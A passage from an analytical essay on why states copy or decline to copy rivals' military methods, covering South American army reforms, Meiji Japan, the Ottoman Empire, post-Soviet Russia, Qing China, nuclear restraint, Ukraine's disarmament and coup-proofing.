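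Gilli and Gilli then allowed for each group's incentive to adopt, which they estimated from how many armored vehicles its enemy had per soldier. The link between organization and adoption was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine tests. Horowitz replied that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, so the number of armored vehicles is a poor measure of incentive. He has a point about the measure, but Gilli and Gilli are right that such tests should account for incentive. The same criticism applies to studies of states, since a state without an aircraft carrier may see no need for one or may rely on an ally.

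### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that even rich, determined states have trouble copying them. They think Waltz's claim that rivals' weapons become similar was true in 1910 but is much less true now.

Copying saves time and money only if the copier already has the industry to use what it learns, and if the inventor's knowledge can spread to others. Both conditions were easier to meet in the early twentieth century. In 1906, Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships, and its navy had ignored early reports about the Dreadnought. Germany still matched the British ships within three to five years, drawing on civilian firms that already made excellent steel and chemicals. Gilli and Gilli report that when the two fleets fought at Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of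 British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The American F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of computer code, while the F-35 of 2015 ran on 5.6 million. Very small errors can ruin such a machine. Three screws that stuck out less than an eighth of an inch made a stealth aircraft visible on radar.

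Much of the knowledge needed to avoid these errors is tacit, meaning that people learn it through experience and cannot fully write it down. It is also scattered among thousands of engineers, so stealing the blueprints or hiring one defector is not enough. Even the country that first made something can lose the knowledge of how to make it. In the 1990s and 2000s, the United States repeatedly failed to reproduce a material it had made for its nuclear warheads in the 1980s. Few records existed, most of the experts had left, and the United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to succeed.

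China's J-20 fighter is Gilli and Gilli's main example. Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters, and China obtained the wreck of a stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia in 1999. China also spent about $22 billion on developing engines between 2010 and 2015. The J-20 entered service in 2017, about twenty years after the program began, yet Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the American F-22, which had entered service twelve years earlier. The J-20 had weaker engines and was easier to detect from the sides and rear.

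Gilli and Gilli's argument about tacit knowledge is convincing, but their comparison with Germany has limits. They compare a ship with an aircraft, and Germany in 1906 had some of the world's best heavy industry, while China in the late 1990s was building planes based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Part of the difference may therefore reflect how far behind each country started. The J-20 has also improved since 2019, and China now builds it in large numbers with Chinese engines. In December 2024, China flew two newer tailless designs. Gilli and Gilli claimed only that China could not catch up quickly and cheaply, not that it was bound to fail.

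Simpler modern weapons can still spread quickly, even from a weaker state to a stronger one. Russia first used Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones in 2022 and was making them itself about a year later. The United States has since fielded a drone modeled on the same design.

Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019), in *Correspondence*, and the political scientist Robert Farley responded to the article. Farley objected that China might trail the United States in stealth but was ahead of every other country. Gilli and Gilli replied to him in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). Farley's point matters for punishment because a fighter inferior to the F-22 could still give China a large advantage over most of its neighbors, though not over Japan or the Philippines if the United States came to their defense.

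## Case histories of states that copied

Counts of railways and aircraft carriers show when a country adopted a technology but rarely why its leaders wanted it, which government archives can help to explain. Resende-Santos used archives for the fullest neorealist study of copying, which explains why Chile, Argentina and Brazil rebuilt their armies on European models between about 1870 and 1930.

Resende-Santos argues that a threatened state copies to balance its rivals, and that it prefers a proven model. Zuo Xiying (2010), in *新精英集团、制度能力与国家的军事效仿行为*, a Chinese study of elites and military copying, notes that Resende-Santos also ties the timing, speed and extent of copying to the intensity of outside competition. This is the easiest of Resende-Santos's claims to check, because it implies that the most threatened country should copy first and most extensively.

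### Why Germany was the model

South American armies had long taken France as their model. Chile sent officers to study there from the 1840s and hired a small French training mission in 1858. These armies came to prefer the Prussian model after Prussia defeated France in 1871, since success in a major war was the best evidence available that a military system worked. Prussia had borrowed heavily from Napoleon after he crushed its army in 1806, and France copied Prussia after 1870. Resende-Santos points out that the two systems had a good deal in common by the 1880s.

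Germany's conscription and its general staff attracted the most interest. Suppose a country drafts 10,000 men every year, trains them for a year, and then keeps them on a reserve list for ten years. Once the list is full, the country feeds and houses 10,000 men in peacetime but can call up 110,000 in a war. A neighbor with 10,000 long-serving professionals pays for an army of the same size but has almost no reserves. The general staff has to plan how to assemble, arm and move the reservists, and it needs schools to train its officers, so a government that copied only one part of this system would have gained little.

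At first, the South American armies filled their ranks in wartime by seizing men from villages and poor neighborhoods. Raúl Madrid and Luis Schenoni's *Military Professionalization and the Decline of Revolts in South America* cites an 1893 Argentine report that only 30 of the army's roughly 1,400 officers had received advanced training or graduated from a military academy.

### Chile, Argentina and Brazil

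Chile was the first to reform its army, although it had just beaten Peru and Bolivia. The historian Andrew Kirkendall, in a review of Resende-Santos's book that the blog Far Outliers quotes in *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), writes that Chile's leaders learned from their victory how much their army needed reform. They began before the war was over because they feared that Argentina would attack next. Winning also made Chile less safe, since Peru and Bolivia wanted their land back.

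In 1885 Chile hired a German mission under Captain Emil Körner and soon opened selective schools for officers and sergeants. It bought Krupp artillery and 100,000 Mauser rifles during the 1890s, and sent 130 officers to Germany between 1895 and 1913. In 1900 it made military service compulsory, replacing the forced levies that Delgado Valdivia (2015) describes in *Deserción, disciplinamiento y alistamiento militar*. According to Resende-Santos, Chile's neighbors had to measure themselves against these reforms.

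Argentina bought German rifles in 1889 but kept its old army organization. Resende-Santos says lack of money was not the reason, since the economy was growing by about 5% a year. By 1896 Argentina and Chile were arguing over their border in the Andes, and Argentina's war minister warned that it was "no longer possible to improvise armies as in the past." The two countries nearly went to war several times between 1898 and 1902. Argentina hired a German mission in 1899, although many Argentines distrusted Germany for helping Chile. It introduced conscription in 1901.

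Brazil was the last of these states to copy. Its first two presidents after the monarchy fell in 1889 were military men who knew how weak the army was, but civilians distrusted the army and powerful state governments obstructed conscription. The state of São Paulo hired French instructors for its own force in 1906, thirteen years before the national army had any. Brazil sent officers to Germany between 1906 and 1912, but even the reformers disagreed about putting Brazilian officers under foreign instructors, as Svartman (2016) explains in *O Exército Brasileiro e a emulação dos modelos francês e estadunidense*. After Germany lost the First World War, some of the officers who had trained there publicly supported hiring the French instead. A French mission arrived in 1919 and stayed for two decades.

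| | Mission that led the reform | Compulsory service | Average armed forces, 1870–1899 | Average armed forces, 1900–1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | German, 1885 | 1900 | 9,400 | 24,900 |
| Argentina | German, 1899 | 1901 | 11,600 | 29,000 |
| Brazil | French, 1919 | Law of 1908, first draft in 1916 | 28,300 | 38,100 |

The order in which the three countries copied fits the theory well. Chile had enemies on most of its borders, Argentina reorganized its army when war with Chile seemed close, and Brazil was the largest and safest of the three. The growth of their forces fits too, since Chile's and Argentina's grew about two and a half times while Brazil's grew by a third. Brazil's change of model in 1919 is good evidence that governments copy winners.

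The dates fit less well. Argentina was rich and bordered a hostile Chile, but took fourteen years to follow it. Ibarrola Zamora also challenges the Chilean date. He argues in *Las reformas de las fuerzas chilenas de tierra* that Chile's army reforms of the late 1880s did not follow the Prussian model and discarded Körner's first measures. Körner then joined the winning side in the civil war of 1891, and his influence grew. If Ibarrola Zamora is right, a domestic conflict did much to lead Chile to adopt the Prussian model, although the quarrel with Argentina gave it a good reason to keep that model.

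Peru doesn't fit the idea of copying the winner. It had lost a war to Chile and badly needed a better army, but in 1895 it hired instructors from France, which had lost the Franco-Prussian War in 1871. The choice was reasonable because Chile already had German instructors and the French army had by then adopted many Prussian methods. It suggests that governments also considered who was already helping their enemies. The countries that sent military missions had their own motives, including sales. Brazil's contract gave France a monopoly on supplying the army with advice and equipment, and the head of the mission, General Maurice Gamelin, secured orders for goods ranging from aircraft to uniform cloth.

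Danger also led to stronger armies only when governments could pay for them. In Madrid and Schenoni's account, South American countries strengthened their armies because of the threat of war, and the export boom made this possible. The region's exports rose almost tenfold in real value between the early 1870s and the late 1920s. Bolivia, Ecuador and Paraguay were poorer and ended up with the weakest armies.

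### What the South American cases leave open

These histories are good evidence of why states copied and of the order in which events happened. An Argentine minister spoke of wanting to match Chile, and the reforms followed. But nobody can observe what Chile would have done if Argentina had kept its old army. Chile and Argentina both copied and never fought each other, so their reforms may have deterred a war, or the two countries might have stayed at peace without them.

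Brazil offers a partial comparison, as a clear case of a country that copied late and suffered no obvious punishment. During the twenty years in which its army lagged behind Argentina's, no neighbor took any of its land. In 1903 it gained the rubber-rich territory of Acre, which Bolivia gave up in return for money and other concessions. Brazil was not defenseless, however, since it was strengthening its navy in those years and was much bigger than Bolivia.

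Paraguay waited even longer. Its defeat in 1870 had destroyed its army, which numbered about 400 men by 1876, and the country did little to rebuild it until the mid-1920s. Paraguay suffered frequent revolts and coups, but no neighbor conquered it. When a dispute with Bolivia over the Chaco region grew dangerous, Paraguay bought foreign weapons, reorganized its general staff and hired first a French and then an Argentine mission. This is the timing Resende-Santos would expect. In the war of 1932–1935, Paraguay beat Bolivia, which had more people and had hired its own French and German missions decades earlier.

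Madrid and Schenoni call the transformation of Bolivia's army "largely illusory" because the army remained small, badly trained and involved in politics. Geography also helped Paraguay, which could supply its troops by river and rail, while Bolivia's troops had to come down from distant highlands. The war is therefore weak evidence about the value of European methods in general, but it shows that a state can hire a military mission without learning much from it.

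Chile may have had a similar problem. Sater and Herwig (1999), in *The grand illusion*, argue that its army looked Prussian but was badly fed, poorly equipped and corrupt, and that some of its German trainers were making money from arms sales and land deals. According to the publisher's summary, their explanation is that German institutions did not suit Chile. Chile fought no foreign war after the reforms, so nobody knows how well its new army would have performed in one.

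Governments also had domestic reasons to copy. Madrid and Schenoni count an average of 22 large revolts by people outside the government per decade between 1830 and 1899, but only nine per decade from 1900 to 1929. They think foreign threats mostly drove the reforms and that the decline in revolts was a side benefit. But Brazilian reformers hoped from the start that a more professional army would keep officers too busy with their jobs to rebel, as some had in 1904. Prestige was a motive too. When a reform serves several purposes, citing a foreign enemy may be the easiest way to get money for it.

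Even so, the number of coups and other revolts from inside the government hardly fell, and Kirkendall notes that reforms introduced by civilians weakened civilian control. Garay, in *Germanización y Fuerzas Armadas*, traces part of the officers' later political outlook in Chile and Argentina to this period. General José Félix Uriburu, who had trained in Germany, led the coup that removed Argentina's elected president in 1930.

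Kirkendall praises Resende-Santos for showing how much each country feared the other two, but calls the book narrowly focused. The blogger who quotes Kirkendall thinks its title is too broad, which is fair, since three neighboring countries can't represent "states" in general. Resende-Santos also chose countries that did eventually copy, so he could compare how quickly they copied, but not how copiers fared against states that refused. Zuo's deeper objection is that neorealists treat outside danger as the main cause of change and neglect the struggle inside each country between those who want reform and those whose position depends on preventing it.

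### Japan and the Ottoman Empire

Japan copied more widely than any South American country. The Tokugawa shoguns had restricted foreign contact for over two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, they signed treaties that limited Japan's control of its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. In 1868 rebels overthrew the shogunate in the name of the Meiji emperor. Many of the new leaders came from Satsuma and Chōshū, two domains that Western ships had bombarded a few years earlier.

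Japan's leaders began by building a central government. In 1871 they abolished the domains, whose lords had kept their own troops and taxes. Two years later they introduced conscription and a land tax payable in cash. In 1876 they ended the stipends of the samurai, the old warrior class, and the following year the conscript army defeated a samurai rebellion. They modeled the army first on France and later on Germany, creating a general staff in 1878 and bringing in a Prussian instructor, Major Jakob Meckel, in 1885. The navy learned mostly from Britain.

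Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. Foreigners lost their exemption from Japanese courts in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. By then Japan had escaped the foreign domination its leaders feared and had begun colonizing its neighbors, starting with Taiwan and Korea.

Comparing Japan with China is informative because both faced many of the same foreign powers. China also built arsenals and bought modern warships. But provincial governors led these efforts, Zuo writes, and conservatives at court outnumbered the reformers, while in Japan the reformers controlled the state. The Chinese government's revenue never exceeded 4% of national income in this period. After losing to Japan, China had to give up Taiwan and pay a huge indemnity, though it survived as a state. This is some of the best historical evidence that copying badly can harm a state, although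 China's size, wealth and recent rebellions make it an imperfect match for Japan.

The victory over Russia is harder to credit to copying alone. Steinback and Childs (2023), in *The Deficiency of Disparity*, use it as an example of a weaker power winning because of the conditions of a particular war, including readiness and each side's ability to send forces where it needed them. Russia had to supply its army over a single railway thousands of miles long, and a revolution broke out at home in 1905. Even with the same European training, Japan might have lost to Russia in a war fought closer to Moscow.

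The Ottoman Empire was at least as exposed to attack as Japan, but its reformers had to fight their own army. Russia annexed Crimea in 1783 and won a war against the empire in 1792, and France invaded Egypt in 1798. Sultan Selim III responded by creating a European-style force, the New Order army, with its own treasury. The army had more than 20,000 men by 1806.

The main opponents were the Janissaries, an infantry corps that had once been among the best in Europe. By this time many of them worked in ordinary trades, and some men on the payroll never served. A new army threatened their income and standing. In May 1807 auxiliary troops guarding the Bosporus mutinied, the Janissaries joined them, and religious leaders approved. The rebels deposed Selim and forced the New Order army to disband.

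Mahmud II, who became sultan in 1808, spent many years preparing to try again. He put loyal men in charge of the Janissaries, won over religious leaders and strengthened the artillery. When the Janissaries rebelled against a new drill in June 1826, his gunners shelled their barracks and killed thousands, and he then abolished the corps. Opposition at home had delayed a modern army for nineteen years, even though the danger from abroad was obvious.

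Russia attacked in 1828, when Mahmud had lost his old infantry and barely begun to train the new one, and the empire lost again. Copying can leave a state weaker for a while, so even a sensible ruler has reason to hesitate when an enemy is near. Muhammad Ali, Mahmud's own governor in Egypt, had massacred the country's old military elite in 1811 and then built a conscript army with French instructors. That army crushed Mahmud's in 1832 and again in 1839. European governments stepped in because they did not want the empire to collapse, so its survival owed more to its rivals' disagreements than to its own reforms.

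### Taliaferro's answer to uneven copying

Taliaferro accepts that outside threats give a state its motive to change, but he thinks its response depends on state power, meaning the government's ability to draw money, labor and materials from society. Good institutions make this easier. So does nationalism, because people give more willingly to a state they identify with. Ideology can help or hinder, because it affects how much people will let the government take. Dall'Agnol (2022), in *From Offsetting to Emulation*, reduces the argument to four predictions.

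| | High outside threat | Low outside threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong state** | Copies proven methods | Innovates |
| **Weak state** | Has difficulty copying | Carries on as before, at least for a while |

This explains a good deal. Meiji Japan belongs in the top left and the Ottoman Empire before 1826 in the bottom left. Brazil was fairly safe and its central government was weak, so Taliaferro would expect it to copy slowly. Argentina in the 1890s fits his theory less well, because it had a dangerous neighbor and plenty of money but still delayed.

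Japan also presents a difficulty, even though it fits the table. The government of 1868 had little revenue and no national army. It became strong through its own reforms, which included taxing land directly and abolishing the domains. State power was therefore partly a result of copying as well as a cause of it. A researcher who looks only at Japan in 1890 will find a strong state that copied well, but won't learn how a weak state started copying. Zuo's explanation is that a united group of reformers had taken control of the government, which fits Japan in 1868 and Egypt under Muhammad Ali.

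Taliaferro's theory would become circular, like Waltz's treatment of exposure, if researchers inferred a state's weakness from its failure to copy. Tax revenue is a separate measure of weakness, and Gennaioli and Voth's figures show that the Ottoman Empire was weak by that measure.

### Russia after the Soviet Union

Russia tried to reform its armed forces in 1992, 1997 and 2003 but did not change them fundamentally. It began a major reorganization in 2008. Dall'Agnol uses these attempts to test Taliaferro's model.

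Dall'Agnol describes the Russia of the 1990s as a weak state facing little outside threat. Wealthy businessmen and regional leaders kept much of the country's revenue from the government, and Russia could still rely on its nuclear weapons. Its army performed terribly in Chechnya from 1994 to 1996, but little changed. In the 2000s Vladimir Putin's government regained control of taxes and major industries. In Dall'Agnol's view, the outside threat also rose when the United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the treaty limiting missile defenses, because such defenses might one day weaken Russia's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

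Taliaferro's model predicts copying at this point, but Russia mostly looked for cheaper ways to counter American weapons. Dall'Agnol therefore adds a third condition, a failure that exposes the army's faults. The short war with Georgia in August 2008 met this condition because Russia won but performed badly. The addition is plausible and would also fit Prussia after its defeat in 1806. But it is easy to fit three conditions to three periods in one country's history. Someone who counted NATO's expansion and its bombing of Serbia in 1999 as serious threats would describe the 1990s differently.

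The Russian reformers modeled their changes on the American armed forces. They wanted smaller units, ready to fight at short notice and linked by modern communications. They replaced most divisions with brigades and abolished the Soviet-era skeleton units, which had officers and equipment but needed reservists to fill their ranks. They planned to cut more than half of all officer posts. The share of equipment that Russia classed as modern rose from about 16% in 2012 to 68.5% in 2020.

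When Dall'Agnol calls the reform successful, he means that Russia carried it out. The reformed military faced a much harder test when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russian columns advancing on Kyiv ran short of fuel, many soldiers communicated over unsecured radios and phones, and the air force failed to destroy Ukraine's air defenses. Many units had plenty of armor and artillery but too few infantrymen. Russia withdrew from around Kyiv within six weeks. In September it called up 300,000 reservists, but it struggled to train and equip them because the reformers had dismantled much of the system for absorbing them. Within a year of the invasion, the defense ministry announced that it would turn several brigades back into divisions.

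Dall'Agnol argued that the reform prepared Russia for war against a major power, while most other analysts thought it prepared the army for small wars near its borders. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine supports the second view. The reformed forces had done well in Crimea in 2014 and in Syria from 2015, where Russia needed only a limited number of good troops, but they were much too small to conquer a country of about 40 million people that fought back. Russia had also copied selectively. It never developed the large corps of experienced sergeants that lets American junior commanders act on their own, and it still relied partly on conscripts who served for only a year.

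The plan was also much to blame. Russian leaders expected Ukraine to collapse and told many of their soldiers nothing until the last moment, which would have hurt any army, reformed or not. Steinback and Childs include Ukraine among their cases of a weaker power that forced a stalemate, and they stress doctrine, readiness and the limits on how much of its power Russia could use. Some of what Russia modernized worked well, including its air defenses and electronic jamming.

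Ukraine had been copying too. After losing Crimea, it brought in Western instructors and began to build a corps of professional sergeants, as Waltz would expect of a state in such danger. Those reforms probably helped it resist the 2022 invasion, along with a large stock of Soviet artillery, many volunteers and Western weapons. But in the summer of 2023, Ukrainian brigades with Western tanks and a few weeks of Western training failed to break through Russia's minefields and trenches. Their instructors came from armies that expect to fight with control of the air, which Ukraine lacked.

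## Case histories of states that held back

Chile, Japan and Russia wanted their rivals' methods, even when they adopted them slowly or clumsily. Other governments could have adopted a rival's weapon or practice but chose not to. Some of them suffered badly and others not at all, depending largely on how exposed they were and what they relied on instead.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

In 1543 Portuguese traders showed their muskets to the lord of Tanegashima, an island in southern Japan. He immediately bought two and told a swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism. Japan was in the middle of a long civil war, and within a few decades the leading warlords had thousands of gunners. The Tokugawa family won the war and founded its shogunate in 1603. Fighting soon became rare, and guns became less important.

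Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made the case of Japan famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He argued that Japan had more guns than any European country in the late sixteenth century and then deliberately went back to the sword. The samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman, and their swords were a mark of rank. Perrin hoped the story would encourage people who wanted to limit other technologies, including nuclear weapons.

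A blog post, lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, gives a similar account of how the shogunate restricted the supply of guns. In 1607 it required gunsmiths to move to one town, Nagahama, and to get approval for every order. The official in charge approved almost none except the shogun's. By 1673 the government was ordering 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next.

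Historians of Japan have corrected much of this. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* compares Perrin's account with the findings of Japanese scholars, including Takei Kōichi, whose books include one titled, roughly, "The Farmers Who Did Not Let Go of Their Guns." In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, Howell (2009) found that guns were surprisingly common in villages. Farmers used them to scare or kill animals that ate their crops, and for most of the period people regarded them as tools. According to the Samurai Archives wiki, the first limits on peasants' guns came in 1657, but farmers with crops to protect and hunters could keep theirs. The elite kept guns too. In *Displaying authority*, Lauro (2012) describes their use at weddings, funerals, hunting parades and New Year celebrations.

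The Japanese kept their guns but stopped fighting wars with them, and few people had a reason to improve them. This makes the case a weaker example of disarmament but a better test of Waltz's argument. Japanese warlords copied a foreign weapon within a few decades when they were competing with one another, and military innovation slowed once one family controlled the country. The warrior class was much the same before and after, so culture alone can't explain the change. The shogunate also had a domestic motive for restricting weapons, since many of the roughly 260 regional lords came from families that had fought against it.

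Japan faced little threat from abroad. China's rulers had no wish to invade, and Europeans, far from home, had few soldiers in Asia. This protection lasted about two hundred years, with warnings before it ended. In 1808 a British frigate entered Nagasaki harbor, took hostages and left with the supplies it demanded. After Britain defeated China in 1842, the shogunate withdrew its standing order to fire on foreign ships.

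Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan in 1853 with four American warships. Two were steamships, and the squadron had guns that fired explosive shells, which Japan's coastal batteries could not match. Japan would have been just as helpless if it had kept every matchlock it owned in 1600, because it lacked steam power, modern artillery and the industry to produce them. Most of these had appeared in the West within the previous sixty years.

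The unequal treaties that followed helped bring down the shogunate, but the state survived and, after the Meiji reforms, regained its full legal rights. The punishment therefore fell most heavily on the regime. If a shogun had bought the latest artillery in 1650, most of it would have been obsolete long before the attack came two centuries later.

### Qing China

China fell behind later than Japan did. Andrade dates the large gap between Chinese and European forces to about 1760 to 1839. In the 1750s the Qing dynasty destroyed the Zunghars, its last powerful rival on the steppe. It then fought mostly rebels and smaller neighbors, while European armies learned from the Seven Years' War and the Napoleonic Wars. As in Japan, a government without a serious rival had little reason to pay for better weapons.

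The lag did China little harm until Britain went to war with it in 1839. Under the treaty of 1842, China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports and paid 21 million silver dollars. British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860, and Russia used the crisis to acquire around a million square kilometers in the northeast without fighting. In 1884 a French squadron destroyed a Chinese fleet at Fuzhou in less than an hour. After 1895 China owed Japan an indemnity worth more than two years of the Chinese central government's revenue.

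By 1842 the danger was obvious, and the scholar Wei Yuan soon urged the government to learn to make foreign ships and guns. The court did little for almost twenty years. Many officials saw the British as a problem confined to the coast, and from 1850 the Taiping Rebellion, which killed at least 20 million people, threatened the dynasty much more directly. Schweller, in *Unanswered Threats*, calls a weak response to a dangerous rival "underbalancing" and finds it most likely in fragmented states where domestic politics constrains elites, a description that fits Qing China well.

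These two decades are strong evidence against the claim that exposed states copy soonest. China had money, skilled craftsmen and no protector, and it had just lost a war. People in Japan read Wei Yuan's book eagerly, and officials there learned from China's defeat before suffering one of their own.

China's losses were among the worst of any state that survived. It was too large for any single power to absorb easily, and its enemies' interests also helped it survive. Once Britain and France had the treaties they wanted, they helped the dynasty fight the Taiping rebels, because a collapsed government could not pay indemnities or protect trade. In 1895 Russia, Germany and France made Japan return the Liaodong peninsula because they didn't want Japan to have it. Fazal found that being caught between rivals usually endangers a state, but China was large enough that its rivals could stop one another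 from taking all of it. The dynasty fell to a revolution in 1912, and the new republic kept most of its territory.

### Nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Many more could have built them. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited estimates that at least 40 countries knew how. About thirty have at some time built a plant to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the hardest step in making a bomb. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

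The states that built nuclear weapons mostly fit Waltz's theory. The Soviet Union copied the United States, and Britain and France wanted protection from the Soviet Union. China feared both superpowers, India had fought China, and Pakistan had fought India. The thirty or so states that held back are harder to explain with the theory.

In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, Waltz (1993) named Japan, China, and either Germany or a West European state as possible new great powers, and he expected Germany and Japan to want nuclear weapons. In 2000 he repeated much of the argument, concentrating on Japan. He wrote that a country rich enough to be a great power that chooses not to become one is a "structural anomaly," and that such a choice is hard to sustain. Japan was near several nuclear states, had territorial disputes with Russia and China, and could not be sure of American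 help. He expected its reluctance to fade with the generation that remembered the Second World War.

More than thirty years after Waltz's original article, neither Germany nor Japan has built a bomb, although China has grown far stronger and North Korea has tested nuclear weapons since 2006. Waltz allowed for delay by writing that realist theory is better at predicting what will happen than when. But a prediction without a deadline can never be proved wrong, and three decades is a long time for an anomaly he expected to end "usually sooner" rather than later. He was more successful on conventional arms, since Japan decided in 2022 to raise defense spending to 2% of national income and buy long-range missiles.

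Germany and Japan have relied on an American promise to defend them. American nuclear bombs are stored in Germany for German aircraft to use in a war, and American forces are based in Japan. Both countries rely on the United States, which has thousands of nuclear weapons, to match their rivals' arsenals for them, so their cases do not show that such weapons are unnecessary. This arrangement makes them dependent on American decisions, and the United States has used its position to stop allies from acquiring nuclear weapons. South Korea abandoned a weapons program in the 1970s under American pressure, and Taiwan shut one down in 1988.

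Japan also has latent capability, meaning the materials and skills to build a nuclear weapon quickly. Waltz quotes a secret foreign ministry report from 1969 that recommended keeping this capability whether or not Japan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Japan joined in 1976 and now owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France.

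How well latent capability works depends on how much warning a government gets. A state that needs a year to build a bomb can safely wait if its ally's promise is likely to weaken over several years, but not if the ally could abandon it during a crisis. An enemy may also attack before the state finishes the bomb. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Iran's ability to enrich uranium gave its enemies a reason to attack, but it had no weapon to deter them, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

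Waltz's comparison of states to firms in a market leaves little room for rivals that punish copying. A shoe store owner who copies a successful competitor doesn't expect the competitor to attack the store. But the strongest states punish attempts to acquire nuclear weapons with sanctions and sometimes force, and they reward states that hold back. The small number of nuclear states is therefore weak evidence that copying brings no security. Many governments may have judged that a finished weapon would protect them but that trying to build one was too dangerous.

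South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, when Cuban troops with Soviet support were fighting in Angola and apartheid had left the country isolated. In 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops. President F. W. de Klerk ordered the bombs dismantled soon after taking office in 1989. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the bombs in 1993. Some observers think his government also did not want to leave them to a Black majority government.

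Nobody has attacked South Africa since it gave up its nuclear weapons. But the threat to the country had already fallen by then, none of its neighbors had nuclear weapons, and giving up its own helped to end its isolation. Waltz's theory can easily accommodate a state that drops an expensive weapon that is no longer useful.

### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its soil, the third-largest stock in the world. It transferred the last of them to Russia in 1996. In exchange, Ukraine received fuel for its nuclear power stations, financial help and the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders but not to defend them. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

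Mearsheimer warned in 1993 that Ukraine could not defend itself against a nuclear-armed Russia with conventional weapons and that no Western state would guarantee its security. The danger was visible at the time, since Russia's parliament claimed the Crimean port of Sevastopol that July. Russia later attacked Ukraine but has not invaded any NATO member, all of which are covered by a nuclear guarantee. Fear of Russia's nuclear weapons also made Western governments slower to send Ukraine tanks and long-range missiles. On this reading, Ukraine suffered because it gave up the one weapon that would have protected it.

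The main objection is that Ukraine never had a usable deterrent. Russian officers held the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers could probably have bypassed the codes eventually, but the country could not make replacement warheads, and its economy was shrinking fast. Keeping the weapons would probably have led to sanctions, and Russia might have attacked in the 1990s to recover them.

Other former Soviet republics make the lesson even less clear. Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up the nuclear weapons they inherited, and Russia has not invaded either, though both stayed much closer to Moscow. Georgia never had nuclear weapons, and Russia invaded it in 2008. Nor do nuclear weapons prevent every attack. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024.

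Ukraine had also neglected its conventional army. During Russia's seizure of Crimea, Ukraine's acting defense minister said that only about 6,000 of the country's 41,000 ground troops were ready for combat. A better army would have been cheaper and safer than a nuclear arsenal, and Ukraine's performance in the war since 2022 suggests that it would have helped.

In 1994 Ukraine had to choose between giving up its nuclear warheads and making a risky attempt to gain control of them, and nobody knows how that attempt would have ended. A working arsenal by 2014 would probably have made a full invasion much less likely, but the case is better evidence of what can happen to an exposed state with no reliable substitute for nuclear weapons. The Budapest Memorandum resembled an alliance guarantee but did not commit anyone to defend Ukraine.

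### What threatened states did besides arming

Alliance guarantees and latent capability are two of many substitutes. In *Historical Reality vs. Neo-realist Theory* (1994), the historian Paul Schroeder reviewed three centuries of European politics and concluded that threatened states often did something other than build up their strength or form a coalition. He described several alternatives:

- Hiding means staying out of trouble by declaring neutrality, ignoring the threat or withdrawing into isolation.
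- Transcending means trying to solve the underlying problem through law or a new agreement. In a German crisis of 1785, some of the smallest states appealed to law and tried to form a union of their own because they could not stop Prussia or Austria by force.
- Bandwagoning means joining the stronger side, for safety or for a share of the gains. After Peter the Great defeated Sweden, smaller powers joined Russia mainly to get a share of the Swedish empire.
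- Specializing means performing a role that other states value, such as being a neutral buffer between them.

A state can follow any of these strategies without an army like its rival's, but each has drawbacks. Bavaria joined Napoleon, became a kingdom in 1806 and gained much land. In return it sent about 30,000 men on his invasion of Russia in 1812, and very few came home. Bavaria survived more through timing than military strength. It changed sides in October 1813, shortly before Napoleon's decisive defeat at Leipzig, and kept most of what it had gained.

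Belgium shows that a specialized state is safe only as long as others value its role more than its territory. The great powers guaranteed its neutrality in 1839 because each preferred a neutral Belgium to one that a rival controlled. The arrangement lasted until 1914, when Germany invaded because it considered the shortest route to Paris worth a war with Britain.

### Rulers who fear their own armies

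Some governments facing a dangerous enemy reject methods that would help them fight, even when they have no good substitute. Talmadge (2016) argues in *Different Threats, Different Militaries* that they often do so because their own officers are the people most likely to overthrow them.

She compares armies by how they promote officers, train, organize command and share information. An army preparing for a conventional war promotes on merit and holds realistic exercises with large units. It lets field commanders make decisions within a single clear chain of command and encourages units to communicate with one another. These practices would also help officers plan a coup. A ruler who fears one may therefore punish capable officers, restrict exercises, make command confusing and centralized, and keep units from communicating. Scholars call such measures coup-proofing.

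Talmadge finds that rulers who fear a coup often keep their officers from becoming more expert, even when they face an intense foreign threat and doing so badly harms national security. This contradicts some earlier work, which held that rulers could protect themselves by making officers more expert, because experts would better understand the risks of a failed coup. Rulers who have little to fear from their officers can adopt effective military practices, but they usually do so only if they face a serious enemy or want to conquer another state.

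Talmadge judges a regime's risk of a coup before assessing its army, using the strength of its political institutions and the history of relations between its civilian and military leaders. The argument would be circular if a bad army were the only evidence that its ruler feared a coup.

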